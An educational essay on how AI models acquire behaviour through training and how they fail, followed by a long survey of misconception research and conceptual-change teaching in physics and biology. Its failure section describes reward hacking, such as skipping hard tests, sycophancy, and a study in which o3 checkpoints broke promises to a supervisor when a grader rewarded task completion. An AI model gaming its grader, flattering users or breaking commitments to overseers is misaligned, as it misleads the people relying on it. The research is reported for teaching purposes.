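# Teaching students how modern AI systems acquire their behavior and can fail

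## How a modern AI system gets its behavior and how it can fail

AI education, often called AI literacy, teaches what artificial intelligence systems are, how they work and how to judge their output. Part of it covers where a system's behavior comes from, including why a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude gives a particular answer and why that answer is sometimes wrong. Experts explain this mostly by training, an automatic process that shapes a system from large amounts of data. Many students instead think that programmers wrote the behavior down as rules, that the system looks its answers up, or that it thinks as a person does. Researchers in physics and biology education have studied similar misconceptions for over forty years, and much of what they found carries over to AI. Recognizing a misconception requires knowing the facts, so this section begins with how the systems work.

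### A program someone wrote and a model someone trained

Suppose a programmer wants software that names the country a city is in. She can write a rule for each city by hand, such as "if the city is Paris, print France." Every answer then comes from a line that a person typed, so if the program puts Paris in Italy, someone can find the line with the mistake and fix it.

A trained model has no such lines. A *model* here is a mathematical function that uses adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, to turn an input into an output. People write code to define the function and run the training, but that code could be much the same for a model of French poetry and a model of tax law. The two models would differ in the values of their parameters. *Training* sets these values by adjusting them automatically so that the model's outputs score better on a chosen measure.

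The smallest example worth working through by hand is a model that continues a text one word at a time. Its entire training data is "Paris is in France. Rome is in Italy. Paris is old." Training means counting which word follows which.

| Word | Next word | Count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | is | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Rome | is | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| is | in | 2 of 3 | 2/3 |
| is | old | 1 of 3 | 1/3 |
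| in | France | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| in | Italy | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |

The model produces a sentence by starting with "Paris", drawing the next word according to the probabilities, and repeating until it reaches "France", "Italy" or "old", each of which ends a sentence. "Is" always follows "Paris", "in" follows "is" with probability 2/3, and "Italy" follows "in" with probability 1/2, so the probability of "Paris is in Italy" is 1 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is old" also have a probability of 1/3 each.

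This model therefore produces a falsehood about Paris one time in three. Nobody intended the false sentence or wrote it as a rule. Nobody stored it either, since it appears nowhere in the training text and the table holds only pairs of words. Every sentence in the training text was true, and the model produced the false sentence from the counts in the same way as the true ones. The table has no faulty entry to correct, because "Italy" does follow "in" half the time.

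Counting gives the same result here as adjusting numbers to improve a score. Let *p* be the probability that the table gives to "in" after "is". In the text, "is" is followed by "in" twice and "old" once, and the table gives those three continuations together a probability of *p* × *p* × (1 − *p*). At *p* = 1/2, this product is 1/8, or 0.125. As *p* increases, the product rises until *p* = 2/3, where it reaches 4/27, about 0.148, and then falls. A procedure that keeps nudging *p* in whichever direction raises the product will settle on 2/3, the value that counting gives. Developers train large models by nudging because no simple count gives the right values for a function with billions of parameters.

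### Pretraining

Developers train a large language model in stages, each starting from the parameters the previous stage produced. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model does the same task as the table, predicting the next piece of text. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents a family of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. They are a good case to follow because the team released the training data and code along with the models.

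The team chose the text: web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and material in many languages. Text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and about 10 trillion of the tokens were synthetic, meaning that software had generated them. The team also chose the size and layout of each model, the proportions of the different sources, and how large the adjustments should be at each step. No person picked the values of the largest model's roughly 379 billion parameters, which were set by training on 15.1 trillion tokens. The team then continued training on the same task with about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text. According to the team, the model gets most of its knowledge and general language ability from pretraining.

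A model of this kind takes more text into account than the word table does. The table chooses each word based only on the one before it, so "Paris" has no effect on which word follows "in". If the table used the previous two words, the chance of "Paris is in Italy" would drop to 1/4. If it used three, the error would vanish, because "Paris is in" leads only to "France", but the table could then only repeat its three training sentences. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a model that reproduces error-free text makes no errors, and neither does one that always answers "I don't know", but both fail at the task of modeling language.

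As the sequences in a table get longer, there is also soon too little text to fill it. The larger K2-Horizon models use about 250,000 different tokens, so there are nearly 16 quadrillion possible three-token sequences. That is about 700 times the 22 trillion tokens in the text on which the team pretrained four of the models. The largest model can take in up to 512,000 tokens at once. Almost every long passage it receives is absent from the training text, so a table would have no row for it.

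A real model has *internal representations* in place of rows. These are patterns of numbers, computed between the input and the output, that correspond to features of the text, so that the model can treat two passages alike when they share the features that matter. Training forms them because they improve the score, and people discover them afterwards, if at all. Researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, report an example found by the AI company Anthropic in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The internal patterns of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 differ according to how easily it could cheat on the training exercise in front of it, a feature that anyone is unlikely to have asked for. When Anthropic's researchers pushed against the pattern for the grader, the automatic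 process that scores the model's outputs, the model's behavior changed and its training score fell.

### Post-training and use

A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. *Post-training* turns it into something that answers, and here the comparison with the word table stops being much help, because the measure is no longer how well the model predicts existing text. (This is one reason why "it only predicts the next word" describes the finished system badly.)

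*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, sorts most of the methods into two families. In supervised fine-tuning, people supply example answers and training makes similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a second model trained on human preferences. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that it can also come from a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known one or runs code to see whether it works.

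For its largest model, the K2 Team ran reinforcement learning separately in five domains, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. The model acted in a practice environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a checking program scored the outcome, and training updated the parameters to favor what had succeeded. The team then merged the five resulting models and trained the merged model further on demonstrations. Anthropic's September 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training toward the values in a written constitution, and paid workers who choose between answers. People therefore control much of this stage, since they pick the demonstrations, the practice environments, the checks and the values to aim for. Training determines how the model comes to score well on them, and a document such as the constitution affects the model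 only through training.

Training can produce behavior that surprises the developers. The K2 Team found that long training on extended tasks made its small models prone to repeating themselves in loops. The team could not fix this by deleting a line of code, so it collected examples of the looping and briefly trained the models further to prefer outputs without it.

After training, the parameters stay fixed while people use the model. For each new token, the model computes a probability for every candidate, a sampling step draws one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text, just as with the table. Because of this sampling, the same question can get different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong.

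People still influence a model's behavior during use through the instructions, documents and tools they supply and the safeguards they put around it. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, but Fable blocks some biology and cybersecurity requests that Mythos allows for approved organizations. Their training data ends in June 2026, so information about later events can reach them only through the text they receive, such as web search results.

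By the end of 2026, this process had produced very capable systems. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists two solved problems in the physics of black holes, three working electronic devices designed from scratch, and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in 30 hours. Fable 5.2 can also work for days on loosely specified engineering tasks while directing hundreds of other AI agents,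 according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

### Five kinds of failure

Systems of this caliber still go wrong, often in ways that follow directly from how developers train them.

*Fabricated facts*, which researchers usually call hallucinations, are plausible falsehoods that a model presents as true. Training fits the model to patterns in text, so when a fact follows no pattern, the model produces something that looks likely instead. Birthdays are the standard example, since a person's name doesn't predict their birthday. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even when the training text contains no errors, as in the Paris example. Post-training could in principle teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests of AI models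 give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right improves the model's expected score.

Fabrication has become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an expert review that Yoshua Bengio chairs. Whether it can be eliminated depends partly on how it is defined. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. In that proof, any departure from the correct answer counts as hallucination, which would presumably include "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues count only falsehoods, which a model can avoid by declining to answer.

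*Shortcut learning* happens when an incidental feature accompanies the right answer throughout the training data. A model can then score well by relying on that feature, but it fails when the feature no longer matches the right answer. Højmark and colleagues cite two well-known cases. One model that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognize which hospital took the image. Another, which developers rewarded for collecting a coin at the right end of a video game level, had learned to run to the right.

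*Bias from data* is a systematic slant in a model's outputs that comes from a slant in the text or ratings used to train it. People who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how a scoring model fitted to their ratings inherits that preference. Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, and uneven amounts of training text are a likely reason. Outsiders can seldom trace a slant to its source. Of the 41 model releases that *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examined, 37 adequately disclosed the amount of pretraining data, but only two disclosed the mix of languages and three the mix of subjects. All 41 came from the more open developers, those who publish their models' parameters.

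*Flattery of the user*, or sycophancy, means agreeing with what the user seems to think, whether or not the user is right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* explains that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, and post-training optimizes for their ratings. This is one of several biases that come from the ratings, but it is worth naming separately in a classroom because an agreeable answer would harm a student who, for example, wrongly tells a chatbot that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun.

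*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the training measure without doing what its designers meant it to capture. It occurs because training reinforces whatever scores well, including any easier route to the score that the designers overlooked. For example, a model that is supposed to repair a program until it passes its tests may instead mark the difficult tests as ones to skip. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* says automatic checks remove one source of the problem, the scoring model that can be gamed. That seems right, but automatic checks can also be gamed, as they are when a model skips tests.

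A related and broader tendency is *reward-seeking*, in which a model's behavior depends on what its training has led it to represent as earning a reward. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tracks the grader behaves identically to one that does what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader favored a certain coding style and users favored the opposite style; in the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If each copy then wrote code in the style favored by the grader in its own documents,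 the grader was steering the behavior.

Later versions sided with the grader more, on average, across 14 coding tests. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the difference between the copies changed comparatively little over the run.

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In this test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool.

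| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents had the grader reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when they had the grader reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference, so the late version mostly broke its promise in the case where, according to the documents, its developers demanded honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), adds a case that involved no promise. A late version was asked for a random odd number, next to a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers, and it returned 4.

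These were unfinished versions that no customer used, and on two of the four main coding tests the rise was smaller and the evidence mixed. The researchers could not explain why. They also checked the method on models with a known history. After Redwood Research, an AI safety group, deliberately trained an open model from OpenAI to hack its rewards, the gap between the two copies in one coding habit grew from 33 to 86 percentage points. The same kind of training widened the gap for a second model, Kimi K2.5, only from 2 points to 15.

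## What a misconception is: three accounts from physics and biology education

A *misconception* is a student's belief that conflicts with the expert account and produces systematic errors, so anyone who knows the belief can predict which questions the student will get wrong. *Misconceptions Reconceived* (Smith, diSessa and Roschelle, 1994) uses nearly the same definition but also requires that researchers be able to work out from the errors what the student believes. A student can be wrong about how an AI system gets its behavior without having a misconception. She may never have heard of training, which is a gap in her knowledge, or she may understand training and write "programmed" by accident, which is a slip.

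For example, some middle-school students compare decimals by ignoring the point and reading the digits as whole numbers. When asked whether 3.4 or 3.671 is larger, they correctly choose 3.671, but only because 3,671 is more than 34. The same method gives the wrong answer for 3.4 and 3.15. A student who was guessing would get about half of each kind of question right, and a careless student would miss a few of both. A student with this misconception gets nearly all of the first kind right and nearly all of the second wrong.

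Loose wording can be hard to tell from a false belief. Astronomers say that the sun rises without believing that it circles the Earth. In *Commonsense Conceptions of Emergent Processes*, the psychologist Michelene Chi (2005) describes an eighth-grader who explained how carbon dioxide leaves the blood in the lungs by saying that "it wants to get out into a lower concentration." Chi considers whether this was only a manner of speaking, but argues that the correct account is no harder to put into words. The student also said that *all* the carbon dioxide would go through, which is better evidence of a false belief because it is a wrong prediction. Molecules cross in both directions, and some stay behind. A teacher can apply the same check to a student who says that a chatbot "knows" something, by finding out whether she also makes wrong predictions about what it will do.

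Misconceptions also differ from myths, such as the supposed link between vaccination and autism. According to *Individualistic and collective causal knowledge structures for understanding sequential and emergent processes* (2023), which presents the latest version of Chi's theory, people who believe a myth don't accept that they are wrong. Students with a misconception often concede that scientists must be right but can't see what is wrong with their own explanation. They tend to answer confidently, and if an interviewer challenges the answer, they readily give a different one that is just as wrong.

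### Thrown balls and giraffes' necks

The standard example in physics is a ball thrown straight up. If we ignore air resistance, gravity is the only force acting on the ball after it leaves the hand. It slows the ball, stops it and brings it back down. Many students add a second, upward force from the hand, which is stronger than gravity at first, fades until the two balance at the top, and is weaker than gravity on the way down. If the forces did balance at the top, where the ball is momentarily still, the ball would stay there. The students' account rests on the belief that a moving object needs a force in its direction of motion. The education researcher John Clement found the same reasoning in problems about pendulums, flipped coins and orbiting rockets.

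The standard example in biology is the belief that species change because they need to. Students explain that giraffes' necks grew longer over the generations because giraffes needed to reach the leaves on tall trees, or that tigers have stripes because they need camouflage. A biologist would say that giraffes already varied in neck length and that those with longer necks left more offspring, so long necks became more common. The students are right that the leaves matter but wrong about how, since no giraffe's neck had to respond to the need. Someone who reasons from need will expect a species to change whenever its surroundings demand it, and will have trouble explaining why so many species have died out.

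Misconceptions like these often survive lessons meant to remove them. Researchers use the term *conceptual change* for learning that reorganizes what a student already believes rather than adding facts to it. They have disagreed for decades about what gets reorganized.

### A belief that works like a theory

On one account, a misconception is something like a scientific theory that the student holds. The best-known model of how students replace such a theory comes from Posner, Strike and colleagues (1982), in *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception*. They assume that learning is rational, meaning that students accept an idea because it makes sense to them and fits the evidence as they see it. They also assume that students can interpret something new only through concepts they already have.

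From the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos they take the observation that scientists mostly work within a few central commitments, which they protect from awkward results and seldom replace. Students, by analogy, usually *assimilate* new information, fitting it into their existing concepts. Only sometimes do they *accommodate* it by replacing or reorganizing the central concepts themselves. Posner and colleagues give four conditions that most cases of accommodation meet:

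1. *Dissatisfaction.* The student has run into problems that her present concepts can't solve and has lost faith that they ever will.
2. *Intelligibility.* She understands the new concept well enough to explore what it would mean.
3. *Plausibility.* The new concept looks able to solve those problems and fits with the other things she knows. Physicists before the twentieth century resisted geologists' estimates of the Earth's age partly because no known process could have kept the sun shining for so long.
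4. *Fruitfulness.* The new concept promises to explain further things and open up new questions.

The researchers illustrated the model with interviews about special relativity, Einstein's theory that observers moving relative to each other measure different times and lengths. The students had just finished a unit on it in an introductory college physics course. One of them, faced with the result that two clocks would disagree, asked, "Time only goes at one rate, right?" She decided that the disagreement meant little because it depended on one's point of view, like the choice of where to set potential energy to zero. A tutor in the course accepted that a moving rod measures shorter but treated the shortening as a matter of perception. Both had assimilated the theory to the ideas of time and length it was supposed to replace.

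This makes the first condition hard to meet. *Cognitive conflict*, a strategy in which teachers present evidence that a student's belief can't explain, produces dissatisfaction only if the student understands why the evidence is a problem, thinks she must reconcile it with her beliefs, cares about being consistent, and fails to explain it away. Posner and colleagues were not surprised that few students are persuaded. Their clearest exception accepted relativity because it correctly predicted how long a meson, a short-lived particle, survives, but even he had drawn a mistaken conclusion from the theory without noticing.

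In *Capturing and modeling the process of conceptual change*, the developmental psychologist Stella Vosniadou argues that students start from a *framework theory*, a set of basic assumptions about what exists and how things behave that they form in infancy. These assumptions limit the more specific theories that children can build from observation and from what other people say. When school science conflicts with the framework, students often blend the two into a *synthetic conception*. For instance, some children who assumed that the ground is flat and heard that the Earth is round pictured a hollow ball with people living on a flat floor inside it.

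Smith and colleagues argue that the usual account of misconceptions contradicts constructivism, the view that people build new knowledge out of what they already know. Many researchers held that misconceptions interfere with learning and that teachers must confront and replace them. But if a student's relevant ideas are all errors to be removed, she has nothing to build the correct idea from. She also has no basis for judging that the expert's idea is better, because she has to construct her standards of judgment too. Smith and colleagues also point out that students switch between correct and incorrect approaches while working on a single problem, which is odd if they are reasoning from a single theory.

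Posner and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. In their model, students keep many of their concepts even during a major change and use them to choose new ones. They expected accommodation to be gradual, with false starts and reversals. That answers the charge that they wanted to discard all of students' existing ideas, but it leaves open which everyday ideas turn into which scientific ones. They also partly accepted their critics' points about rationality. A 1990 version of the model made room for motivation and for knowledge that people can't put into words, according to diSessa's *A History of Conceptual Change Research* (2014).

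Vosniadou and Skopeliti (2013) reply that students switch because learning science is slow and breaks up a framework that was fairly coherent at first. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since consistent answers count as signs of a framework and inconsistent ones as signs that it is breaking up. To get evidence that could count against the theory, researchers would have to question students before they have been taught anything about the subject.

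### An explanation assembled from pieces

Andrea diSessa, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks intuitive physics consists of many small, loosely connected ideas, so there is often no theory to replace. He calls this view *knowledge in pieces* and the ideas *phenomenological primitives*, or p-prims. Each p-prim is a simple generalization from everyday experience, for example that more effort brings a bigger result, that things stop unless something keeps pushing them, or that opposing influences can balance.

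On this view, a student who explains the thrown ball may be making up the two-force story as she goes. The throw brings to mind the idea that a force gets things moving. The ball keeps rising, so she thinks it needs a steady push, and its pause at the top suggests a balance. She may never have combined these ideas before, and a different example might lead her to a different story.

The pieces aren't wrong in themselves. Smith and colleagues note that "motion implies a force" fails for thrown balls but reasonably explains why electric current is proportional to voltage. Likewise, "multiplication makes numbers larger" works for children until they meet fractions. Learning then consists largely of finding out where an idea works and connecting it to others. Even the two-force story is partly useful, since the "force" that the ball carries upward resembles what physicists call momentum.

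Experts rely on the same pieces of knowledge as novices. In one physics problem, a small cart sits on top of a large one and is tied to a second small cart, which hangs over the edge from a pulley. The task is to find how hard to push the large cart so that the small ones stay in place on it. A novice imagined wind holding back the cart on top. An expert introduced a "pseudoforce", an extra force added to treat an accelerating object as if it were at rest. The psychologist Jill Larkin, who published the two solutions, saw them as fundamentally different ways of thinking. Smith and colleagues reanalyzed them and argue that both people were looking for something to balance the hanging weight. The expert's advantage was being able to justify the pseudoforce and develop it into a full solution.

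If this is right, teachers should start from something students already understand correctly and extend it to the new case, a strategy called *cognitive bridging*.

If students assemble their explanations on the spot, it is hard to explain why so many give the same wrong account of the ball. Their account resembles the theory of impetus, which Jean Buridan discussed in the fourteenth century and which holds that a moving object has an internal force that gradually fades. The psychologist Michael McCloskey took this resemblance as evidence that students hold a real theory.

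A defender of knowledge in pieces can answer that everyone has pushed heavy objects that stopped when the pushing stopped, so similar problems bring the same pieces to everyone's mind. The uniformity may also come partly from the choice of questions. Smith and colleagues complain that researchers have mostly used problems on which students' ideas fail, and they cite evidence that students may predict an object's motion differently when they watch a simulation than when they look at a still picture. This is a good reply, but its defenders need to say beforehand which features of a problem will bring up which piece. Otherwise the reply fits any pattern of answers and can't be tested.

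### A concept in the wrong category

Chi explains misconceptions at a more basic level. People sort the world into broad kinds, such as objects and events, and expect different things of each. For example, a piece of glass could be blue, but a baseball game couldn't. A student who puts a concept into the wrong kind will expect it to have properties it can't have. Chi first applied this idea to students who treat heat as a substance when it is really a process. The explanation didn't work for diffusion, the spreading of a dye through water, because students already know that diffusion is a process. She therefore distinguished two kinds of process, *direct* and *emergent*. The table gives five of her ten contrasts between them.

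| | Direct process: blood circulation | Emergent process: diffusion of dye in water |
|---|---|---|
| What the parts do | Different parts do different jobs, such as pumping or opening a valve | All the molecules do the same thing: move and collide |
| What each part interacts with | Certain other parts only | Any other molecule |
| Order of events | One step after another | Everything at once |
| When the visible flow stops | The parts stop too | The molecules keep moving |
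| Relation to the overall result | The parts serve an overall function | No molecule acts in order to produce the result |

Chi claims that students treat emergent processes as direct ones. Geese form a V because each goose flies where the air rising off another bird makes flying easiest, but students typically say that the goose at the front tells the others where to go. A squadron of planes in the same formation does have a leader. The giraffe answer involves a similar mistake, because it gives a purpose to a process that has none.

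This would explain why some errors are easy to correct. Circulation is a direct process, and in one study fewer than 5% of eighth- and tenth-graders knew that blood travels in two loops, one through the lungs and one through the rest of the body. Yet when a text addressed eighth-graders' false statements about circulation, directly or indirectly, 77% of those statements could be corrected. Chi argues that the students already had the right kind of process in mind and only needed better details. The comparison with diffusion is suggestive, but the two processes also differ in other ways, such as whether students have to think about invisible molecules. Chi points out that some emergent processes involve nothing invisible. A traffic jam, for example, can move backward while every car in it moves forward.

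For errors about emergent processes, Chi recommends *category shift*, teaching that moves a concept from the wrong basic category to the right one. In *Learning About Emergence and Heat Transfer*, Chi gives an example of an easy shift, reassigning whales from fish to mammals, which most students manage because they already know what a mammal is. Students don't already have a category for emergent processes, so teachers have to build it first. *Addressing robust misconceptions through the ontological distinction between sequential and emergent processes* suggests that understanding sequential processes comes more naturally because people grow up with stories, in which one event leads to the next.

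Critics can object that students' wrong answers vary too much to come from a single mistaken category. Chi replies that a student may draw on any of the ten properties of a direct process, alone or in combination. The 1,023 possible combinations account for the variety, but a theory that permits so many wrong answers does little to predict which one a student will give. Chi acknowledged in 2005 that she had not yet done systematic empirical work to support the new distinction.

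Interview evidence doesn't settle the matter either. *Individualistic and collective causal knowledge structures for understanding sequential and emergent processes* argues that when students replace one wrong answer with another, they are turning to a different feature of the same mistaken kind of process. It cites diSessa's interviews for examples, but diSessa could just as well say that each challenge brought a new piece of knowledge to mind.

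### What each account predicts about AI

Views this flexible are easier to compare on a new subject, where their supporters have had less time to fit them to the results. *What students' learning of representations tells us about constructivism* argues that the theory-like and piecemeal views lead to different predictions about students once someone spells the views out. An example is the belief that programmers wrote an AI system's behavior as rules, applied to two systems a student might use in one afternoon, the face recognition on her phone and a chatbot.

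If the belief is like a theory, the student should apply it the same way in both cases, saying that programmers entered rules for telling faces apart and rules for answering questions. She should also fit what she hears about training into this belief. On learning that developers train chatbots on large amounts of text, she might conclude that programmers study the text to write better rules. This would be a synthetic conception, much like the hollow Earth.

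If a student assembles her explanation from pieces, it should vary with the example. Unlocking a phone with her face is like comparing two photographs, so she may say the phone has a picture of her and checks it. A chatbot holds a conversation, so she may say it understands her. Her answer could also change if the teacher asks why the system made a mistake instead of how it works.

Testing this requires asking the same students about both systems, because class totals alone can't distinguish the two accounts. Suppose that 60% of a class explains face recognition by written rules and 60% explains chatbots that way. The share giving the rule explanation for both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and it would be 36% if the two answers were unrelated. A result near 60% would favor the theory account, and one near 36% would favor the pieces account. The question also has to be about something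 the two systems have in common. A phone stores numbers computed from its owner's face and compares new images with them, so a student who mentions storage for the phone but not for the chatbot may be right.

Applying Chi's account requires deciding what kind of process training is. Training looks largely emergent, since billions of parameters change by small amounts, nobody assigns any of them a role, and the behavior comes from all of them together. The fit isn't perfect, because the adjustments happen one after another and developers choose the data and the measure. Still, a student who assumes that someone must have directed the behavior has two obvious candidates, the programmers and the machine itself. If a teacher convinces her that no programmer wrote a rule about Paris, she may go on assuming a director and decide that the system worked out for itself what to say about Paris and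 chose to say it.

A category error should therefore survive counterevidence, but so should a theory-like belief, at least for a while, because students fit new evidence into their existing beliefs where they can. The student's next explanation is more informative. If she has a theory, she will keep the rules and explain the evidence away. If she has made a category error, she may drop the rules but will name something else that directs the chatbot. If she is working from pieces, the evidence may change her mind about the chatbot without changing her explanation of the phone.

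## How physics and biology teaching changes misconceptions, and by how much

Researchers have tested cognitive conflict, cognitive bridging and category shift in hundreds of studies. Lessons that use these strategies usually work better than ordinary teaching, but estimates of the benefit range from modest to very large, depending on how researchers made the comparison.

### Four methods in the classroom

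*Predict, observe and explain* is a common form of cognitive conflict. Suppose many students in a class believe that a light bulb uses up electric current. The teacher sets up a battery and a bulb, with a current meter on each side of the bulb, and asks everyone to write down what the meters will show and why. Students with the misconception will predict a lower reading after the bulb. The teacher then closes the circuit, and the two readings are equal. Students need to write their predictions down because a student with only a vague expectation can decide afterwards that she expected equal readings all along. Students can also blame the meters, so the teacher has to spend time having them try to explain the result. The teacher can then introduce the idea that the bulb takes energy from the circuit while all of the current flows on.

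*Bridging analogies* are a form of cognitive bridging. Clement's best-known example concerns a book lying on a table. The table pushes up on the book as hard as the book pushes down, but many students say that the table is merely in the way. The teacher starts with an anchor, Clement's term for a case that students already get right. In this example, the anchor is a hand pressing down on a spring, because students can feel the spring push back. Most students don't think this applies to tables, because tables are rigid. The teacher therefore adds cases in between, such as a book on a foam pad and a book on a thin board that sags, and asks at each step whether the new case is like the last one. At the end, the teacher explains that the atoms in a table are joined by bonds that behave like stiff springs. To show that even a solid table bends, the teacher can shine a light onto a mirror lying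 on the table and then step onto the table, which makes the reflected spot on the wall move.

A *refutation text* states a misconception, says that it is wrong and explains the correct account. One about giraffes might begin, "Many people think that giraffes' necks grew longer because giraffes needed to reach high leaves. This is not how it happened," and then give the biologist's explanation. An ordinary textbook passage might give only the explanation. Some researchers reserve the name *conceptual change text* for a version that opens with a question, so that readers commit to an answer first. *Thirty years of conceptual change research in biology* (Aleknavičiūtė, Lehtinen and Södervik, 2023) reports that students in biology classes have usually read such a text alone and then discussed it with the teacher. It mentions one study in which the text did not explicitly contrast the misconception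 with the scientific idea and did not produce conceptual change.

*Teaching the category first* follows from Chi's theory. Students learn about a general kind of process before they study the difficult topic. Before a unit on electricity, they might watch a simulation of dye spreading through water and discuss whether any molecule controls the spread, or whether the molecules stop moving once the color is even. The psychologist James Slotta and Chi tested this approach in 2006 with electric current, which students often picture as a substance that leaves the battery and gets used up. Undergraduates who took a computer lesson on emergent processes before studying a text about electricity improved more on problems about current than students who studied the text without that lesson.

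### The Force Concept Inventory and Hake's survey

To find out whether such lessons work, researchers need a test that students can't pass by reciting definitions. A *concept inventory* is a test whose wrong options are based on misconceptions that students hold. The most influential is the Force Concept Inventory, which David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992. It covers basic mechanics, and its options include the upward force that some students believe a thrown ball carries from the hand. Hestenes later reported that nearly 80% of students in introductory college physics could state Newton's third law, the rule behind the book and the table, at the start of the course, but that fewer than 15% fully understood it at the end, as measured by the inventory.

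In 1998 the physicist Richard Hake, in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected before-and-after results from 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students, using the inventory or an earlier version of it. Classes that start with different scores are hard to compare, since a class that begins at 80% can't rise by 40 points. Hake therefore used the *normalized gain*, the rise in a class's average score divided by the largest rise that was possible:

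normalized gain = (% after − % before) / (100 − % before)

A class whose score rises from 20% to 60% and one whose score rises from 80% to 90% both have a normalized gain of 0.5, because each gained half the points it was missing.

Fourteen of the courses were traditional, meaning they made little or no use of *interactive engagement*, in which students work through ideas and get immediate feedback from each other or the instructor. The University at Buffalo's *Evidence of Active Learning's Effectiveness* reports an average normalized gain of 0.23 for the traditional courses and 0.48 for the other 48. A class that starts at 40% would finish at about 54% with the lower gain and about 69% with the higher one.

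The traditional result is arguably more striking, since students in those courses made less than a quarter of the possible improvement. The comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence because nobody randomly assigned students or instructors to a type of course, and Hake acknowledged that instructors were more likely to send in results from courses that had gone well. Interactive engagement also covers many activities, so the survey can't show which ones made the difference.

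### What the meta-analyses found

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies. Because the studies use different tests, researchers first convert each result to a common scale. Most in this field use Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely students' scores spread around the average. It includes a small correction for studies with few participants. Hedges' *g* is unrelated to normalized gain, for which Hake also used the letter *g*.

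For example, suppose scores on a test have a standard deviation of 15 points. A *g* of 0.41 then means students taught by the new method scored about 6 points higher on average than the comparison group, and a *g* of 1.10 means they scored about 16 points higher. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the new group would outscore about 66% of the comparison group in the first case and about 86% in the second.

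*Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022), a meta-analysis of 44 comparisons with 3,869 participants, found an overall effect size of 0.41 for refutation texts compared with other ways of presenting the material. *Effectiveness of Conceptual Change Strategies in Science Education* (Paçacı, 2022), a doctoral thesis published as a journal article in 2023, is a meta-analysis of 218 studies with 18,051 students. It found an overall effect size of 1.10 compared with traditional teaching. In biology alone, Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues found an effect size of 0.75 across 33 studies.

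Paçacı also compared the three strategies. Cognitive conflict had an average effect of 1.10 in 150 studies, cognitive bridging 1.06 in 30, and category shift 0.88 in 9. The estimate for category shift is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 1.26, and the differences between the strategies could be due to chance. All three effects are large, but these results don't show that lessons based on one theory work better than lessons based on another. The strategies may work for the same reason, such as making students think about the misconception at all.

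The biology results support Chi slightly more. Effects were much larger for blood circulation (1.68), a direct process, than for evolution (0.70), an emergent one. But only three studies covered circulation. Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues describe photosynthesis as partly direct and partly emergent, yet its average effect was 0.51, lower than that for evolution.

Effects vary widely around the average. Paçacı reports a *prediction interval* of 0.19 to 2.38, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study would probably fall. At the bottom of this range, a teacher would barely notice the improvement. At the top, nearly every student taught the new way would outscore the average student taught the old way. In Paçacı's analysis, study characteristics such as region and subject together explained only about 35% of the variation.

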